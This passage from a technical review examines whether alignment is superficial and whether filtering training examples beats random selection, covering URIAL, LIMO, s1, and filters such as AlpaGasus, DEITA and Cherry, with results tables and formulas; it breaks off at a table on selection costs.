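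Models that reason at length before answering fit the second claim less well. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), Li, Yang and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with much smaller models that had no reasoning training. The share of positions where the models disagreed on the next token fell to about 20% early in the answer, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. A small reasoning model disagreed little with the large one throughout, so the gap probably comes from training rather than size. The disagreements were mostly over words such as "wait" and "perhaps" at the start of sentences, which seem stylistic but also mark where a reasoning model begins to check its work.

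In the most recent test, *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes on six open base models and their post-trained versions. Probes are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations. In every model, the probes almost always classified statements correctly as true or false, including statements with a negation. Several base models still answered poorly when asked whether the statements were true, and post-training corrected their answers. This supports the first claim, since the information was present before post-training.

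Post-training can also make a model worse at using what it represents. When Laubrock tested whether models could tell if German texts were by a person or an AI, the probes again did well, but post-training lowered the accuracy of the models' answers on average. He then added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a fine-tuning set. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages it now tended to label human messages as AI and AI messages as human. A small number of labels was enough to change how the model used its knowledge, but the change made its answers worse on texts unlike the labelled ones.

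### Alignment by prompt alone

If alignment mostly selects a style, a prompt might be enough to align a model without any training. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed text of 1,011 tokens placed before every user request. It describes a helpful and honest assistant, then gives three questions with carefully written answers. One question is about renewable energy, and another is about how to torture a friend who stole money. The answers restate the question, go through numbered points and end with a friendly summary. The answer about the friend offers sympathy and suggests better alternatives.

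GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the results from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth, engagement and safety. With URIAL, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its developer's fine-tuned version. Llama-2-70B with URIAL also scored higher than its RLHF-trained version, by 4.74 to 4.67, but the weaker Llama-2-7B scored lower than its own, by 4.33 to 4.47. Style made a large difference, as Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18 when the prompt contained plain examples without the special format or the description of the assistant. Lin and colleagues do not recommend URIAL as a general replacement for training, which they say may still be needed for coding, mathematics and agent tasks.

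Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who also wrote *Long Is More for Alignment*, tested URIAL on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). They used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, developer's aligned version | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, developer's aligned version |
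|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the aligned versions only on the first turn, and only for two models that Lin and colleagues had already tested. With the stronger models it trailed the aligned versions by a wide margin, especially on the second turn, which the single-turn examples in the prompt did not cover.

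URIAL's success also came partly from the settings used to generate text. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalized repetition. With these settings and no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, so URIAL's three examples added only about 0.4 points. This result is further evidence that a base model has most of the necessary ability.

The examples conveyed more than a style. Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 on the first turn with six examples in the prompt, but 2.13 when the researchers paired each question with the answer to a different question.

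Zhao and colleagues then compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples, which GPT-4 Turbo had helped to create. On the first turn, prompting stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, fine-tuning matched prompting up to 50 examples and did better with more. On Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompt, which had 20 to 30, so prompting was roughly 100 times as label-efficient. This advantage held only for single-turn requests. On the second turn, fine-tuning was clearly better on both models. A project with only a few dozen good demonstrations should try them in a prompt before fine-tuning, and test longer conversations before relying on the result.

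### Accuracy keeps rising with more examples

The third claim predicts that performance levels off after a small number of examples. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* tested this on tasks with answers that can be checked. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on training sets that grew from 100 examples to as many as 10,000. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D approximately as a power law:

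P = a · D^(1/b)

For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, a was 19.47 and b was 7.66. The formula gives 36% accuracy with 100 examples, because 100^(1/7.66) is 1.82 and 19.47 × 1.82 is about 36. Each doubling of D multiplies accuracy by 2^(1/7.66), or 1.095. The fitted curves for Llama-3-8B give these scores:

| Task | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 5,000 examples | Relative gain per doubling |
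|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 36% | 48% | 59% | 9.5% |
| Following instructions, trained on Conifer | 46% | 56% | 64% | 6.0% |
| Following instructions, trained on Dolly | 38% | 43% | 46% | 3.3% |
| Coding | 33% | 36% | 39% | 3.0% |

A project that went from 1,000 to 5,000 examples would gain 11 points in mathematics but fewer than 3 in coding. A few examples are therefore nearly enough for some tasks but not for others.

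The type of example can matter more than the number. Conifer's prompts, like those in the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, contain many explicit constraints, while Dolly's are ordinary requests. According to the fitted curves, it would take almost 4,000 Dolly examples to match 100 from Conifer.

The curves are approximate. For questions that require combining several facts, the formula predicts 28% with 1,000 examples, but the study reports 36% for a model trained on that many. A power law also cannot hold indefinitely, since the mathematics curve would pass 100% accuracy at about 280,000 examples.

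To find out what the extra examples improved, the researchers had GPT-4o classify the wrong answers by type of error. The training answers had a set format, with a series of smaller questions leading to a marked final answer. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors fell further with 1,000 examples and again with the full training set.

This is strong evidence against the third claim and weaker evidence against the second. The models may have gained a new ability to reason, or they may have learned to use an existing one more reliably. The researchers allow for both explanations.

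They also tested the first claim directly with 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended. One was that Miley Cyrus's "Flowers" was Spotify's most streamed song of 2023, and a harder question asked who the artist's father was. Before fine-tuning on the events, Llama-3-8B answered 12% of the harder questions, and a copy that had first practised combining facts on 2,700 older questions answered 27%. After fine-tuning, they answered 37% and 55%. Post-training can therefore add knowledge. It is less clear that earlier post-training makes that knowledge more useful, because the practised copy already had most of its lead before it learned about the events.

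### High win rate, low accuracy

The same study shows that a win rate can hide a lack of ability. The researchers compared two Llama-3-8B models, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 from the test task. They also had GPT-4o choose between the two models' answers, using LIMA's judging prompt.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | LIMA model preferred | Task model preferred |
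|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Combining several facts | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

The judge preferred the LIMA model's answer on all but 15.6% of the mathematics problems, although that model was right on only 14.7% of them and the task model on 46.5%. The task model must have been right and the LIMA model wrong on at least 31.8% of problems (46.5 minus 14.7). The judge therefore preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of problems (31.8 minus 15.6).

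The researchers attribute this to the judge's preference for the conversational style of the LIMA model's answers. The task model wrote terse calculations in a fixed format. A judge prompted to check the final number would probably have ranked the models differently, since GPT-4o can easily do school mathematics.

On the questions that required combining facts, the judge's choices agreed with accuracy, so win rates are not always misleading. They can also be the right measure for requests such as advice on a difficult conversation, where tone is part of what the user wants. But a win rate alone does not show whether it is misleading. Where answers can be right or wrong, a project also needs at least a small set of questions with known answers.

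The result also suggests another explanation for the flat grades in LIMA's quantity test. If style stops changing after about 100 examples and the grader mostly rewards style, the grades will stay flat even while accuracy rises.

### Measuring superficiality in bits

Much of the disagreement comes from vague words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a measure of how much information someone must add to a pretrained model for it to reach a given score.

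They define a task T by its possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a function S(x, y) that scores output y for input x. In school mathematics, x might be "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", and S gives 1 to the answer "five" and 0 to a wrong answer. A program P has the score

score(P) = average of S(x, P(x)) over inputs x

The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches it:

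C(T, δ) = length of the shortest P with score(P) ≥ δ

If the program may also use a model's weights, θ, the quantity becomes

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest P with score(P given θ) ≥ δ

The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task. A program that solved 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would need its own way of reading English, planning a solution and doing arithmetic, so it would be very long. With access to a good language model, the program might need only a few lines of code and a prompt. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis says that many useful tasks have a high C(T, δ) but a low C(T, δ | θ).

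No procedure can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built some programs that contain a prompt, some that contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering, and some that contain ready-made changes to the weights. The model itself compresses any text in the program to −log₂ π bits, where π is the probability the model assigns to the text, so highly probable text takes very little space.

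On GSM8K, a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the accuracy of Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The shortest programs mostly used prompts, and the code for a prompt took 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program used one, the compressed prompt took up only 654 bits (82 bytes). A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much larger ones did not substantially improve on that.

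The team also compared versions of two smaller models at different stages of training. With random weights, Olmo3-7B never exceeded 1.1% on GSM8K with any program. After pretraining, it could reach 67.6%, but this took a program of about 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no gain. By this measure, post-training shortens the program needed to reach the high scores that pretraining makes possible.

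SmolLM3 fits the hypothesis less well. After pretraining, its GSM8K accuracy levelled off at 58.4%, and reaching that level took a program of about 50 billion bits. That is about as large as the model itself (3 billion parameters at 16 bits each, or 48 billion bits). Post-training raised the best score to 82.8%. The developers of both models had included GSM8K's training questions in post-training, which may explain part of the improvement.

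This definition resolves some of the conflict with *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, because a short program can bring a large gain while the last few points still require much more information. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not say how short a program must be, or how high a score it must reach, for adaptation to count as superficial, so almost no result could refute the hypothesis.

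### Few bits do not mean few labels

A program's length does not include the data used to find it. The programs that store changes to the weights came from training on complete datasets, with 395,000 examples for mathematics and about 37,000 for instruction following. Two adapters of the same size have the same length in bits, even if one was trained on 1,000 labels and the other on 395,000.

To find a fourth example for the URIAL prompt, Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates and scored each resulting prompt on MT-Bench, which has 80 conversations. The best candidate raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61. The final prompt contains only four examples, but finding the fourth took at least 8,000 judgments. GPT-4 Turbo made them cheaply. Crowd workers would have cost $10,400, at Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per judgment.

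Bits also don't measure human effort. The answers that Zhou and colleagues wrote for LIMA average 334 tokens. If a model gave each token a probability of one half, an answer of that length would compress to 334 bits, or about 42 bytes, regardless of how long it took to write.

However, if a few labels are enough to reach a score, a fairly short program can reach it too. With 1,000 examples, for instance, the program can store them in compressed form and train on them. Results such as LIMA's therefore support the hypothesis as Vergara-Browne and colleagues define it, but a project cannot use their own results to decide how many labels to buy.

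### A thousand examples of mathematical reasoning

In early 2025, two projects extended the hypothesis to competition mathematics, where LIMA-style training had seemed least likely to work. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on long written solutions. Their main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 difficult problems for secondary-school students.

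*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started with tens of millions of problems, removed those that existing models could solve easily, and kept 817. It used solutions that explained each step and checked intermediate results, some written by people and others by models such as DeepSeek-R1. Training on these examples raised the model's score on the AIME problems from 16.5% to 57.1%. The abstract gives the improvement as "from 6.5% to 57.1%", but 6.5% is the score after training on 100,000 examples from another dataset, NuminaMath, which made the model worse. Training on 114,000 examples with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a closer comparison than NuminaMath, gave 50.2%. The paper did not test 817 problems chosen at random from the same pool.

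In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) included a random baseline. They collected 59,000 questions, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a solution to each, and selected 1,000 that were difficult and covered 50 subjects. The table also includes MATH500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 PhD-level science questions).

| Training of a 32B Qwen model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
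|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 selected examples | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek's 800,000 examples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

The selected examples beat the random ones on all three tests, but the evidence is weak. On AIME, the model solved 15 of 30 problems after training on the selected examples and 11 after training on the random ones. On GPQA Diamond, the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero. On MATH500, the random examples raised the score by 6.6 points, compared with 9 for the selected ones. The two papers also report different AIME scores for the model before training, 16.5% and 26.7%, which shows how much scores on so few problems depend on the test procedure.

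Muennighoff and colleagues raised the AIME score further, to 56.7%, without more training. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait", which often led it to find a mistake.

They suggest that the ability to reason was already in the model and that the 1,000 examples activated it. This explanation fits well with the finding that an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the training solutions to be correct. The model can't have learned much reliable mathematics from these solutions, but it could have learned to work longer and check its steps. *LIMO* offers a similar explanation, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats it, describing reasoning as "latent in pretrained weights".

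That wording leaves out a stage of training. Both projects started with the Instruct version of Qwen2.5, which its developers had already post-trained, so the results do not show what 1,000 examples would do for a model that had only been pretrained.

As with Alpaca, selection mostly saved computation. Training on the 1,000 selected examples took 7 GPU hours, compared with 394 for all 59,000. But Gemini had to write all 59,000 solutions first, because the selection used their length as a sign of difficulty.

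### Dependence on the base model

*LIMO* also provides the clearest sign that these results depend on the starting model. Ye and colleagues trained an earlier model of the same size and design, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It solved 10.0% of the AIME problems and 60.4% of MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer Qwen2.5 model. They attribute the gap to the larger amount of good mathematical text and code in Qwen2.5's pretraining data, although Qwen2.5's developers may also have improved the training that followed pretraining.

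The source of the solutions also matters. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiment, going from 1,000 examples to 59,000 brought almost no improvement, yet DeepSeek's 800,000 examples took a Qwen model of the same size to 72.6% on AIME. The plateau in the first experiment therefore cannot have been the limit of what a 32B Qwen model could learn. Gemini, which wrote the solutions for the 59,000 questions, scored 60.0% on AIME itself, and a model that learns by imitation often struggles to do much better than its teacher.

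Follow-up studies disagree about what happens beyond 1,000 examples. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) cites work that found a fairly low ceiling when researchers enlarged datasets of this kind. But *NaturalThoughts* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B kept improving on general reasoning tasks with up to 500,000 examples. The larger Llama-3.3-70B also kept improving up to 100,000, the largest set it was given. Starting from questions in *LIMO* and *s1* worked better than random selection, but more examples still helped.

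For smaller models, imitating a few solutions may not be the best use of a limited dataset. *LIMR* (2025) compared this approach with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and learns from whether its answers are right. It found reinforcement learning particularly effective for smaller models with limited data. Training on 1,389 selected problems worked at least as well as training on the full set of 8,523. Each problem needs a known answer but not a written solution, so it takes people much less work to produce.

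## Filtering training examples for quality

Zhou and colleagues picked training examples for LIMA by hand, but few projects can do that with a pool of 50,000 or more. Since 2023, researchers have built filters that score every demonstration in a pool and keep the highest-scoring ones. They usually call the scored property "quality", but they have used the word for very different things, such as a high grade from a judge model, a difficult prompt, a long answer, or an answer close to what the model would already write.

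Every filter chooses m demonstrations from a pool of N, so the fair baseline is again m demonstrations drawn at random. The early filters became known because a model trained on the m selected demonstrations beat one trained on all N, which is a less informative result.

### Grades from a judge model

The simplest filter has a judge model grade each answer. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT grade the accuracy of the answer in each of Alpaca's 52,002 demonstrations from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 demonstrations that scored at least 4.5 and trained LLaMA on them with Alpaca's settings. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to Alpaca's on all four test sets, and the training time for the 7B model fell from 80 minutes to 14. Three people also compared the 13B models on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the model trained on the filtered data won 63 comparisons, lost 33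 and tied 64.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model on a random sample of the same size. GPT-4 rated the filtered model higher than this one too, but the gaps on standard benchmarks were small. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the filtered 7B model scored 12.20% and the random one 11.59%, a difference of one problem. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the filtered model scored 38.8%, the random one 36.9%, and the one trained on all of Alpaca 40.9%.

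When ChatGPT sees examples one at a time, it tends to give most of them similar grades. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, designed a filter called DEITA to get around this problem. It combines answer quality with the complexity of the prompt and the diversity of the selected set:

1. ChatGPT rewrites each of 2,000 Alpaca prompts five times, making it more demanding each time, for instance by adding a constraint.
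2. ChatGPT sees all six versions together, ranks them and scores their complexity.
3. The researchers train a 7B LLaMA model to predict the complexity score, c, from the prompt alone.
4. They repeat the process with successively improved answers to get a second model, which predicts a quality score, q.
5. They score every example in the pool as c × q and sort the pool by this product.
6. They go down the list and add an example only if its similarity to the nearest one already chosen is below 0.9. They stop when they have enough.

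Because the scores are multiplied, a demanding prompt with a poor answer (5 × 2 = 10) ranks below a moderate prompt with a good one (3 × 4 = 12).

In the original tests, Liu and colleagues selected 6,000 examples from a pool of 300,000. A 13B LLaMA model trained on them scored 6.46 on MT-Bench. Models trained on randomly selected examples scored 5.84 with 6,000 examples and 6.03 with 10,000. Selecting examples by simple ChatGPT grading, in the style of AlpaGasus, gave a score of 5.61, worse than random selection, although the team could afford to grade only 50,000 of the examples.

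DEITA also matched the full pool with only 3,000 examples, which the team describes as a 100-fold reduction. The comparison with random selection shows only that the reduction in training examples is at least 1.7-fold, since 10,000 random examples did worse than 6,000 selected ones. The true reduction may be much larger, but those scores do not show how much.

### Difficulty and disagreement

Other filters use the model that is about to be trained. The Cherry method, from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, measures how little a prompt helps the model predict the answer. For a question Q and an answer A of N tokens a₁ to a_N, it computes the average loss per token with and without the question:

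s(A | Q) = −(1/N) · Σ log π(aᵢ | Q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

s(A) = −(1/N) · Σ log π(aᵢ | a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

The instruction-following difficulty (IFD) is the ratio of the two:

IFD(Q, A) = s(A | Q) / s(A)

Suppose the average loss on an answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa is 4 when the model is given only the answer, and 0.4 when it is also given the question about South Africa's president. The IFD is 0.4/4 = 0.1, so the model already uses the question well to predict the answer. For a poem on a given theme, the prompt might lower the loss only from 3 to 2.7, an IFD of 0.9. Cherry keeps the examples with the highest scores but discards any above 1, because a question that makes its answer harder to predict probably does not match it.

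A pretrained model is poor at evaluating instructions, so the method first trains it briefly. It groups the pool's prompts into 100 clusters, takes ten examples from each, and trains the model once on these 1,000 examples. The resulting model scores the whole pool, and the final training starts again from the original pretrained model.

In a 2023 study by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred a model trained on the top 5% of Alpaca examples, as ranked by the Cherry method, to one trained on all of Alpaca. Human judges agreed, preferring the 5% model on 49 of 100 prompts and the full-data model on 26. On WizardLM, a second dataset, the model trained on the top 10% beat the full-data model by only 37 to 31, a gap that chance could explain. Models trained on random samples of 5% to 15% of Alpaca did worse than the one trained on the full set. However, MMLU scores fell by about 5 points on both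 datasets when models were trained on the selected examples, so the judges may have missed a loss of knowledge.

IFD compares the model with one written answer, although many prompts have several good ones. A high score may therefore reflect an unusual format or tone. Answer divergence, introduced by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, ignores the written answer. The model generates five answers to each prompt with settings that encourage variety, and the method converts each answer into a vector of length 1, v₁ to v₅, from the model's internal activations. With μ as the average of the five vectors, the spread is

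D = 1 − ‖μ‖²

A second quantity, I, measures whether the answers differ in several ways or in just one. If γ₁ is the variance along the direction in which the answers differ most, then

I = 1 − γ₁ / (total variance)

The final score is 0.6 · D + 0.4 · I. If all five answers are the same, D and I are both zero. If three answers agree and the other two agree on something unrelated, D is 0.48, but I is zero because all the variation lies between two points. The score is then 0.29. Five unrelated answers give a D of 0.8, an I of 0.75 and a score of 0.78. To keep the selection varied, the method groups prompts into 1,000 clusters and takes the highest-scoring prompts from each, in proportion to the cluster's size.

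### Length and fit

The crudest filter keeps the longest answers. Zhao and colleagues used it in the experiment that beat LIMA's training set, reasoning that long answers contain more to learn and are harder to memorize. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave most of the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers a grade of only 3.5, so AlpaGasus would have rejected them. Still, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on all 1,000 to one trained on the 1,000 examples with the highest grades.

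Judge models favor long answers, so the 425 human judgments that Zhao and colleagues collected are better evidence. They told the evaluators to disregard length, and the model trained on the 1,000 longest examples had a 71.0% win rate against one trained on all of Alpaca. But the evaluators may not have been able to disregard length fully, and the study did not compare the model with one trained on 1,000 random examples.

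The GRAPE filter keeps all the prompts and chooses among their answers. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, collected several good answers to each prompt, mostly from different language models. They computed π₀(y | x), the probability that the base model gives answer y to prompt x before fine-tuning, and kept the most probable answer. The idea is that familiar wording lets the model learn the task without disturbing what it learned in pretraining.

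On 350,400 prompts with about three answers each, training on the answers GRAPE chose beat training on randomly chosen answers by 3.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.8 for Mistral-7B and 2.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and conversation. It also beat training on all 1.58 million available examples. In a separate experiment on reasoning, training on answers chosen to fit the student model beat training on answers written by the much larger Llama-3.1-405B by 2.7 to 13.8 points.

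However, a closer fit doesn't always improve results. Zhang and colleagues trained base models on answers from a fine-tuned copy of the same model, which should fit very well, but average scores were lower than with the original answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average fell from 36.8 to 29.4. They attribute the decline to a loss of variety.

### Tests against random draws

The developers of each filter had chosen their own pools, budgets and benchmarks. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, tested AlpaGasus, Cherry, DEITA and length selection under the same conditions. They trained LLaMA-7B on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from four pools, in more than 60 configurations, and compared each filter with three random draws of the same size.

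The researchers measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. Only DEITA consistently beat the random draws, and its advantage shrank by nearly 15% between 5,000 and 10,000 examples. The ranking of the other filters depended on the pool and the number of examples chosen. Cherry was the best filter for choosing 5,000 examples from Dolly, a pool of 15,000 demonstrations written by Databricks employees, and the worst for choosing 10,000. Some of these reversals may be noise, since chance can move a win rate by about 6 points with the 300 prompts the researchers used.

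The best filter also depended on the benchmark. AlpacaEval win rates had little relation to accuracy on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, and at larger budgets the relation was almost negative. Random selection came last on MMLU but was competitive on an average of seven similar tests. The MMLU ranking means little, because models trained on 1,000 selected examples all scored between 34.3% and 35.4%, regardless of the filter and pool.

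The filters do seem to detect something useful. As a control, Diddee and Ippolito drew random sets only from examples that every filter had rejected, and models trained on those sets did worse than the others in most tests. An ordinary random draw seems to do well because it includes enough good examples.

In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran the test on two much larger pools: OpenHermes, with a million examples from 16 sources, and 440,000 English conversations between users and ChatGPT from WildChat. They chose 10,000 examples with each of six filters and made five random draws. Among the filters, DiverseEvol repeatedly adds examples unlike those already chosen, ZIP selects a set with little repeated text, and cross-entropy selects the examples that the model predicts least well. The scores below are averages over tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding,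 knowledge and instruction following.

| Training set | Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | Qwen2-7B, WildChat | Llama-3-8B, OpenHermes | Llama-3-8B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random draws | 57.0–59.3 | 58.5–59.6 | 51.6–54.0 | 52.8–54.4 |
| Cherry's IFD score | 55.1 | 57.4 | 48.7 | 53.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.0 | 60.4 | 47.6 | 54.1 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 59.7 | 53.5 | 52.1 |
| ZIP | 58.8 | 60.5 | 52.9 | 54.6 |
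| Longest examples in each cluster | 58.2 | 58.6 | 56.2 | 55.5 |
| The whole pool | 59.7 | 61.7 | 57.2 | 54.6 |

Xia and colleagues report that none of the six filters was significantly better than random selection, with p-values from 0.30 to 0.92. This test was weak because it compared scores across tasks on which the same model might get 40% or 80%, and differences that large can hide an improvement of a few points. The averages are more informative. No filter beat the mean of the random draws by more than 1.5 points, and none beat it in all four columns.

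Selecting by length did better with Llama-3, where choosing the longest examples within each cluster beat every random draw on both pools, but it made almost no difference with Qwen2. The researchers suggest that weaker base models gain most from long examples. They did not test AlpaGasus or DEITA, because having an outside model score a million examples would cost too much, so they have no results for the one filter that Diddee and Ippolito found reliable.

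### Newer claims and replications

The best recent evidence for filtering comes from a study of answer divergence by Li, Wang and colleagues. They chose 10,000 examples from each of three pools and averaged the results of five training runs for every method. The pools included CoT, which has 100,000 examples with step-by-step reasoning, and Alpaca-GPT4, a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4.

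| Model and pool | Whole pool | Random | Cherry's IFD score | Answer divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 47.2 | 46.1 | 48.9 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, WizardLM | 49.6 | 48.0 | 50.2 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, CoT | 40.2 | 38.7 | 44.3 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 64.0 | 66.8 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WizardLM | 63.3 | 64.7 | 64.1 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CoT | 59.4 | 60.1 | 61.8 | 62.7 |

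Answer divergence beat random selection by 2.3 to 6.5 points. Cherry's score beat random selection in five of the six rows, which is better than it did in the million-example test. These pools are smaller and each has a narrower range of sources, so random selection may be easier to beat.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the method is sensitive to its settings. On Alpaca-GPT4 with Llama-3, replacing the 1,000 clusters with 500 or 2,000 lowered the score from 50.9 to about 46, no better than random selection, and using only D or only I lowered it to below 44. The default settings did work on every pool and both models, so they were not simply tuned to one test. Second, both models were Instruct versions, which their developers had already aligned. Qwen2.5 scored lower when trained on the whole pool than on a random 10,000 examples, so some of the benefit may come from choosing examples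 that do less damage to a finished model, and a base model may not gain as much.

Other recent results are mixed. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that models trained on the 1% to 15% of the data chosen by its filter outperformed the original Alpaca model, while random subsets always did worse than the full set. That test used LLaMA-7B and Alpaca, the same combination on which the 2023 filters had looked good. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the best single filter changed with the task and the size of the model. For all three models it tested, training on random subsets gave average reasoning scores within about 1.2 points of training on the whole pool.

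Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested five measures of difficulty on Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, using three sets of multiple-choice questions. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best method. Their explanation is coverage, meaning how well the selected examples represent the whole pool. They grouped the examples into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the pool, P, with its share of the selection, Q, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

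JSD(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

The divergence is zero if every cluster has the same share of the selected examples as of the pool. If the pool is half science and half cooking and a filter picks only science, the divergence is 0.22. Random selection always had the lowest average divergence, and lower divergence went with higher accuracy (correlations between −0.71 and −0.90). A difficulty filter may find informative examples but take too many from the same few topics.

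Xia and colleagues had found similar evidence. Applying the cross-entropy filter within clusters instead of to the whole pool raised its average score on OpenHermes by 4.9 points for Llama-3 and 3.2 for Qwen2, but this only matched ordinary random selection.

### Noisy pools, rare topics and known targets

A simple calculation shows why a clean pool leaves little for a quality filter to do. Suppose a share p of the examples is useless but harmless, and all the others are equally good. A random draw of m examples contains (1 − p) · m good ones, and a perfect filter needs only that many to do as well:

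largest possible ratio = 1 / (1 − p)

The ratio cannot exceed 1.05 if 5% of the pool is useless, but it can reach 2 if half is. Filtering is more valuable than this when bad examples harm the model or when the good examples differ widely.

Liu and colleagues compared filters on a pool of 300,000 generally good examples and a weaker, more repetitive pool of 100,000. Selecting examples by their quality score beat random selection on MT-Bench by 0.35 points on the better pool and 0.74 on the weaker one. But filtering helps more on a noisy pool only if the filter can recognize noise. Cherry's IFD score did about as well as random selection on the better pool (5.91 against 5.84) and far worse on the weaker one (2.46 against 4.93). IFD favors examples that are hard to predict, and some are hard to predict because they are broken or very short. On OpenHermes, the prompts with the highest IFD scores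 averaged just 42 tokens.

A pool of clean examples can also cover topics unevenly. If a topic makes up 0.1% of a pool, a random sample of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of missing it. Pandia and colleagues addressed this by dividing a pool into as many clusters as they wanted examples and taking one from each. On their single-subject question sets, the method did about as well as random selection. When they kept only a small share of Tülu 3, a training mixture that covers many kinds of task, the method beat random selection and all the difficulty filters.

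Filtering has a clearer purpose when developers know what the model will have to do. LESS starts with a few examples of the target task. It computes the direction in which training on each one would move the model's weights, then looks in the pool of training data for examples that would move them in a similar direction. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on Llama-2-7B with 500 to 10,000 training examples and five target tasks. When selection cycled through the target examples, picking the nearest match to each in turn, LESS clearly beat the other methods on three tasks. Random selection often did worse at the smallest sample sizes but matched many of the filters at larger ones.

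Nayak and colleagues found that the advantage of LESS depended on the pool of training examples. With a newer pool, methods that used less compute to find similar examples did as well or better. In some cases, even the strongest methods failed to improve on the model without further training. LESS also needs a real target task. When Xia and colleagues gave it 1,000 random examples instead, its selection scored below all five random selections in three of their four comparisons.

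*Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) also uses a validation set from the target task to select examples. Its best selections lowered the loss on test answers at least as much as doubling the number of training examples did. When the pool and the target came from the same dataset, the gain over random selection was small, as the coverage explanation would predict. But loss does not always track the quality of the answers a model generates, as LIMA's training showed.

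### The cost of selection

Scoring a pool of training examples can cost more than training on it. Diddee and Ippolito priced both on a rented eight-GPU machine at about $8 an hour, and added the ChatGPT fees for AlpaGasus.

| Pool | Training on everything | AlpaGasus selection | DEITA selection | Cherry selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
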